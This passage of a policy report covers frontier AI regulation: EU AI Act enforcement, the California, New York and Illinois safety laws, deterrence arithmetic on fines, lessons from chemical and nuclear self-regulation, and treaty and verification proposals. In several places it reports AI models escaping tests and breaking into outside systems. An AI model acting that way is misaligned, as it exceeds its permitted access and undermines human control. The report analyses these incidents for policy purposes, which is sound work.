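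There was still pressure for a law in December. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. Microsoft wants governments to build on the industry's existing standards but keep authority over the requirements. That would preserve much of what the two agreements have achieved while making participation mandatory. Congress would still have to decide what happens when a model fails, because a testing requirement alone wouldn't stop a developer from releasing it.

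## Binding AI law in the European Union and three US states

While Congress argued over a testing law, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that bind frontier developers. Developers must disclose how they manage risks and report serious accidents, and a public authority can fine them if they don't, but they don't need a licence. The laws therefore give some idea of how much binding rules can achieve when the government has no power to refuse permission.

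### European duties and an optional code

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

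The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security or society. These risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. At the speeds in the earlier table of training times, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains that the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

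The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is optional, and a company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright rules.

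Both companies must still comply with the law despite refusing the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Unlike a firm that refuses a purely voluntary agreement, Meta has the same duties and faces the same maximum fine as the companies that signed.

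Refusing to sign the Code leaves Meta freer to argue that the Act requires less than the Code does, which a signatory could hardly argue after promising to follow it. But Meta has to make its own case that it meets each duty. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, so signing might reduce a company's penalty.

### The Commission's powers

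The duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for denying the Commission access to a model.

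The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch what they test. The Commission appoints any outside experts and checks whether they have recently had contracts with a developer, whereas under the White House accord each company chooses its own auditor.

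The Commission had less leverage before August. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without obtaining access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since begun testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission's new powers don't fully explain this change, because Anthropic offered the agency access before they came into force. However, a developer that refuses a formal request now risks a fine.

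Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission) lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the Commission could do no more than impose fines, and that blocking a model might not matter if people could still get it online. But under the July regulation, the Commission may, in urgent cases, stop a company from offering a model while it investigates. A company might argue in court that a procedural regulation can't create such a strong power.

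Even a valid block may be easy to get around. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says that a developer can announce that it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

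The Commission's AI Office began enforcement with a team of only 36, The Next Web reports. The agency that runs American export controls has 500 to 600 staff, but it also has far more companies to watch.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

The Commission's first cases arose from the summer's accidents. On 26 August it confirmed that it had sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

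OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests, had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

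The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains how the Act's definitions support this defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, and it defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. On this reading, a company testing an unreleased model isn't yet its provider, so it has no duty to report what the model does.

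The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act.

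The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it poorly fits an accidental escape, even though a model that hacks another company is acting in the real world. The broad reading, which would cover such an escape, fits the Act's purpose better, since a model can cause the harm the Act is meant to prevent before anyone sells it. The narrow reading is closer to how product safety law usually works, and a court could plausibly choose either.

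The facts of each incident will matter too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that developers may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack but did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report.

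Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". Until the Commission or a court decides, developers can't be sure whether they must report an escape or whether their rivals would. This uncertainty weakens one of the main benefits of a binding law, that each company can count on the others having the same duties.

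### Three state laws compared

The state laws put more weight on disclosure. They share much of their wording, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says they appear to be deliberately coordinated.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
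| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | Safety framework and risk assessments | Safety framework and risk assessments | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
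| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the state emergency management agency receiving audits |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |

A safety framework under these laws is much like the voluntary ones that companies promised in Seoul. Illinois, for example, requires a developer to state the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of catastrophe, what it would do about the danger and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer can still weaken its framework later. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

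Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defend this approach as an answer to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may fix bad rules in place, and if they wait, a serious accident may come first. California's law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and later legislators can use. Singer and colleagues consider the law a first step. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. (Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that handles incident reports.)

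Gallagher objects that California's law has no mechanism for independently checking whether a company followed its framework. Illinois comes closest to requiring such a check. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state.

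As under the White House accord, the auditor checks a company mainly against the company's own standards. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where a specialist non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has defended California's refusal to prescribe standards, arguing that the technology changes too fast for officials to write good ones. A specialist body could meet much of that objection by revising its standards more often than a legislature could. But it would need experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

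### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of California's SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Failing to follow a published framework now violates the law, whereas before SB 53 it would have been an embarrassment at most.

OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and didn't require the disputed safeguards for this model. Its safety report partly supported its critics. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

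Outsiders could easily detect the possible breach and attribute it to OpenAI, because OpenAI had published both the rule and the facts. Proving it would be harder, because a court would have to interpret a framework that OpenAI had written itself. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read unclear penal rules in favour of the accused, and it isn't obvious which approach would apply here. If courts favoured the accused, a company could protect itself by writing its framework vaguely.

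California does not appear to have brought a case over the release. That doesn't mean OpenAI complied, since prosecutors often keep investigations confidential and may decline a case for lack of time or evidence. This silence leaves other developers unsure whether an ambiguous framework is a defence, and leaves the public without an official answer on whether OpenAI broke the law. A regulator required to publish its decisions would have settled at least the second question.

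### What the fines could deter

Even if California won such a case, the penalty might not matter much. Gallagher reports that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion and that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue can release a model a month early by skipping required safety work. If the early release raises that month's revenue by 5%, the developer gains about $83 million. A fine deters the developer only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds that gain.

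| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Chance of paying needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| New York | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Not even certainty is enough |
| Illinois | $3 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| European Union | $600 million | About 14% |

Even if only a tenth of the extra revenue were profit, that profit would be more than twice the highest state fine for a single violation. California's fines could exceed the gain if the state treated one release as many violations, though it would need 84 of them to exceed $83 million.

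The European fine is large enough to deter this breach if the Commission catches and fines one offender in seven. It would deter a fast-growing company less, because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover. If the developer had earned only $5 billion the year before, the maximum would be $150 million, and the Commission would have to catch and fine about 56% of offenders. The fine also might not deter a breach that avoided a much longer delay. If skipping the work brought the release forward by six months and raised revenue by 10% over that period, the company would gain $1 billion, more than the largest possible fine.

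A ban from the market could therefore be a stronger threat. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose up to $333 million in revenue for each month it could sell nothing there. It would lose less if the ban covered only one model and customers stayed with an older one.

The state laws can influence companies despite their small fines. Large companies usually try to obey the law, and a finding against one could damage its reputation or help people who sue it. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for their legal duties, so the laws evidently affected their behaviour. But a company that weighed only the fine against the revenue would have little reason to delay a release for any of the three states.

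### Leaving the market and changing the law

A company can legally avoid the AI Act by keeping a product out of the EU. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a Llama model that could process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, although its dispute was mainly about data protection law. Withdrawal is a form of leakage, since the company can keep developing the same model for everyone else. But the developer in the example would give up $4 billion in yearly sales to avoid a maximum fine of $600 million, and complying would presumably cost far less than either. A developer could more realistically threaten to hold back a single model or launch it in Europe a few months late. The cost of leaving gives the EU influence over foreign developers, except those with few European customers.

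A company can gain more by lobbying to weaken a law than by withdrawing from the market, because it keeps its customers. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement was removed after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite a fierce campaign by technology companies. Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that campaign. Anthropic had publicly supported disclosure and incident reporting in the state, according to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026). Support from two leading developers is consistent with the idea that a firm may want rules that also bind its rivals, though such firms can also afford audits more easily than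 newcomers can.

The European Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help European industry compete, and the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. Companies that want weaker enforcement therefore have support from both governments. Like the dropped American export rules, a weaker AI Act would free every company from the removed requirements at once, including those that had already paid to comply.

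Congress could also override the state laws through federal pre-emption. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended pre-emption for AI while proposing no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

Developers have a fair interest in following one set of rules instead of several, so supporting pre-emption isn't always an attempt to escape regulation. The Senate draft of September, for example, would have replaced the state laws with a federal power to block unsafe models. But a company that supports pre-emption only when the replacement is weaker is trying to escape regulation, even if it says it wants consistency. In Illinois, the delay before the audit requirement takes effect helps such a company, because it gives Congress until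 January 2028 to override the requirement.

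## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

AI companies' pledges are only a few years old, and most of the laws that bind these companies are newer. The American chemical and nuclear power industries have much longer experience with self-regulation. Each set up its system after a disaster, and researchers have studied both. The chemical programme had no real penalties and doesn't seem to have reduced its members' pollution. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation, but it had the backing of a government agency that could close a reactor.

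### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt every chemical company, because most of the public didn't distinguish between them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash surveyed trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

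In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks work in much the same way.

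King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Members could have improved because the heads of lagging companies were embarrassed to face the others at meetings, or because better-run companies gave them advice. But a company could also join for the good reputation and change nothing, and heavy polluters had the most to gain from that reputation.

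The study used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government record of factory emissions, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members made up about a tenth of the companies and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size and line of business in the same year.

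Large, well-known companies joined more often, and so did those that polluted more than others in their line of business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind each year by about 6% of the typical difference between companies. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than two for members. When King and Lenox looked only at what changed as companies joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that membership slowed improvement is therefore weak, but none of the four main estimates suggests that membership sped it up.

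The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to the companies outside it.

### Later studies of pollution and accidents

The effect of Responsible Care is hard to measure because companies chose whether to join. If companies that found pollution hard to cut were keener to join, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method. Suppose a company joins because regulators are pressing it about a plant in New Jersey. That pressure has no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana, so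 if the Louisiana plant pollutes more or less than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme is a likely cause.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled about four years of progress. This finding is harsher than King and Lenox's, but it depends heavily on the correction. In the earlier version's uncorrected figures, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell faster than non-members', by 11.8% a year against 2.6%. The correction could also give a misleading result if a company under pressure in New Jersey moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown that the programme reduced pollution than to conclude that it caused an increase.

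The same two economists found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar ones gave a lower estimate of 0.66, which still implies savings of $180 million a year.

The programme reduced accidents but not pollution, although it had the same members and the same lack of penalties in both cases. The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company that learned from its peers how to prevent explosions had good reason to use the advice even if nobody checked.

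### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the industry was answering its critics by pointing to a modernised management system and outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditor to certify its management system and had to renew the certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013).

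Certification doesn't appear to have helped. In the final version of their study of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results don't rule out a small benefit. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to improve.

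The certificate's design is another likely reason. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and could certify it without requiring lower emissions. The AI audits under the White House accord and the Illinois law have a similar weakness, which even an honest, independent auditor can't do much to fix.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's minimum requirements wasn't enough, and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. Nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

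INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. In 1991 it did so about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The inspectors compare the plant with standards above the legal minimum and give it a confidential grade. At an annual meeting, chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, so a poor grade embarrasses the person who can order and fund changes. The grades also affect the premiums that utilities pay to their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

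INPO also warns its members about faults. In February 1990, it alerted them to wrongly adjusted pressure-relief valves, which had caused trouble at several plants. Utilities could share such lessons freely because they mostly sold electricity in separate areas, at prices set by state regulators, and so rarely competed for customers.

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account of this system. Its publisher says it details "the surprising success of self-regulation" after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The law reinforces this dependence by making reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant.

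INPO has no legal authority of its own, but a utility that ignores it risks action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well as embarrassment. The NRC licenses every reactor, conducts its own inspections, fines violators and can suspend or revoke a licence. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

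### Doubts about the nuclear record

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's effect hard to separate from the effect of those rules.

The combination did not always work, either. After a two-year investigation, POGO, a group that monitors the government, accused the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) of letting significant safety problems persist for nearly 20 years. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting American plants for more than two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. According to Lochbaum (2017), managers there had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and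 inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

Self-regulation can also weaken the regulator it depends on. In 1982 the NRC reduced its special inspections of how plants were managed, because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings are confidential, so the public might never have heard of these problems.

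INPO's secrecy is easier to defend than that of the White House's August framework for AI. It lets members speak frankly about their mistakes, and the NRC's inspectors can still read INPO's reports at each plant. The inspectors must also make sure the utility has officially reported any significant safety problem. American AI regulators have no comparable right to read the findings of the auditors that AI companies hire.

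### How AI developers compare

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Leading AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | About a tenth of companies, with a third of plants | Every American nuclear utility | Varies by agreement, with important absences |
| Who inspects | The company itself | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Mostly evaluators the company chooses |
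| Consequence of doing badly | Embarrassment | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible referral to the NRC | Bad publicity, and fines under some laws |
| Regulator in reserve | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Could suspend a reactor's licence | No licensing agency |
| Competition between members | Substantial | Little | Intense |
| Shared harm from one accident | Reputation | Reputation, and by law part of the cost | Reputation and the threat of new laws |

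AI developers most resemble nuclear utilities in their small number. INPO covered 26 utilities in 2010, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, and fewer than 26 companies build frontier models. Developers also share some of the blame for accidents, as the European Commission's questions to more than 30 companies showed. But an AI company can gain customers when a rival has an accident, and no law requires it to pay part of the rival's damages.

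The greatest difference between the nuclear power and AI industries is competition. A developer that explains how its model broke out of a test may reveal to its rivals how it trained the model. AI companies already have a forum for sharing information, but under those conditions it won't make them as frank as INPO's members.

AI developers also lack a regulator that could back up a peer inspector. The European Commission has strong powers but no formal link to any industry-run inspection body. The US export controls on Anthropic came without published conditions that a peer inspector could cite. Full membership and a regulator in reserve are the conditions in the table that a legislature could most easily provide. A legislature could require every frontier developer to join an inspection body and let that body refer serious failures to an agency that can stop a release.

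The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill took INPO as a model for oil companies but wanted their self-policing to supplement government oversight. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Legal pressure in other industries

*Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) describes Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's research on an Environmental Protection Agency programme in which American plants in many industries promised to monitor themselves. On average, plants that joined had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. The improvement was clear at plants with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of it at plants with a history of violations. Regulators relaxed their scrutiny of the plants that joined, as the NRC had when it cut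 its special inspections.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when plants keep their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were the least likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

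If AI companies behave like factories regulated under the Clean Air Act, regularly inspecting all of them would make them more likely to keep their voluntary commitments than occasionally threatening one of them would. The commitments would also work best at the companies that need them least. However, the rules for those factories had been settled for decades, whereas AI developers and officials still disagree about what counts as safe.

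### How much two industries can prove

The chemical and nuclear industries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish which difference mattered. INPO might have succeeded because of the NRC, because its members hardly competed, or because reactors are similar enough for utilities to learn from each other. INPO continued after some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which is weak evidence that low competition wasn't essential. But it may have become less effective even though it survived.

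Researchers can still check how self-regulation worked within each industry. If Responsible Care failed for lack of penalties, heavy polluters should have joined readily, members should have improved no faster than others, and auditors without power should have changed little. The studies broadly support all three predictions. In the nuclear industry, INPO turned to the NRC in two cases when its own influence wasn't enough, but these cases can't show how often the mere possibility of INPO doing so persuaded a utility to act.

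The contrast between accidents and pollution comes from a single programme, so differences between industries can't explain it. It suggests that AI companies will regulate themselves best where a failure hurts them directly, such as the theft of their model weights. They have less reason to slow down for the public's sake.

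## Proposals for a regime that covers every country

A national law leaves foreign developers free. Companies that have to slow down at home lose ground to foreign rivals, and a dangerous model built abroad can do as much damage as one built at home. A regime that covers every country would require governments to accept common rules, let others check their compliance, and lose something if they refused. Two proposals describe how this might work. One would ban further progress towards the most powerful AI, while the other would let development continue but reserve advanced chips for countries that regulate it.

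### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote the stricter proposal. They want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods is catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text, intended as an example for negotiators to revise.

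The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council that acts only when its members all agree. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. The limits on training are far lower than any in current law:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
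| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at one hundredth of New York's training compute threshold, so it would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better training methods would make this cap less effective over time, as they would any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or a factor of a hundred in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which is probably its most controversial part.

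Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, move it into a declared facility and list it in a register, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few hobbyists. The draft calculates that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. About 750 chips, the number allowed under the American rule on remote access, would take only 16 days.

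Members of the treaty could sell chips to one another under supervision, but by default they would refuse sales to non-members. If a member suspected a secret project, it could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

A serious flaw in this draft is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries use their own satellites and spies, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

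A member accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

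These penalties might deter a small country, but they are much less convincing against the United States and China, which have the most chips. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a war. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they leave this possible remedy out of the draft.

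The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that existing models could do much to advance AI research. METR later found that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, which suggests that this has changed. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would require more intrusive monitoring.

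### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a Cambridge paper published in July 2025, aims for safer development, with no general halt. It proposes four institutions:

1. Each country regulates its own frontier developers, beginning with risk assessments before large training runs and eventually requiring permission to train and release models.
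2. An International AI Agency sets common standards, checks that countries and companies follow them, and helps to spread the benefits of AI. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency hasn't found compliant.
4. The United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in a public-private project.

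The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries their reason to join. To import 50,000 chips for a new data centre, for example, a country would have to pass a law on frontier AI, then admit the agency's auditors and satisfy them. If it later repealed the law, the deliveries would stop. Its existing chips would keep working, but Belfield argues that chips go out of date too quickly for a country to compete for long on a stockpile.

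Only a few governments would have to agree before this could start. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the homes of the companies that dominate the supply chain. Many steps in that chain have one to three suppliers, whereas the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules have six to 59 manufacturers each. A first register of chips could draw on reports from only six companies.

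Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The MIRI draft needs China as a founder, which makes it much harder to start than Belfield's plan, but Belfield's plan initially leaves out the country with the strongest developers outside the United States. China could gain access to chips by complying later, an option the export controls as first written did not offer.

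The plan is also slow for a field in which developers now measure their leads in months. Belfield would let the agency grow gradually out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and notes that the IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

### Verifying what countries declare

Inspectors would have to count the chips, visit the buildings and find out what the chips were doing. Ansari rates how ready the tools for each task are:

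| What inspectors want to know | Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Power readings and heat images | Usable now, but only for rough detection |
| Whether a building matches its declaration | Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Who holds each chip | International register | Near-term |
| Where a chip is | Timed signals | Near-term, using software |
| How much computation a chip has done | Meter inside the chip | Needs research |
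| Which training run produced a model | Proof of training, as in Shavit's design | Needs research |
| Whether every government approved a run | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

The tools that a treaty needs most tend to be the least ready. This matters less for the MIRI draft than for a treaty that depends on remote checks, because the draft would start with inspectors and cameras inside data centres and have any chips they couldn't check switched off. Inspectors could also replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. This method is becoming less effective, however, as start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents over ordinary internet connections.

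Tools for a treaty don't have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its meter, but Ansari doubts that even a very capable one could do this to thousands of chips. Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar standard, using seals and cameras that are likely to reveal tampering.

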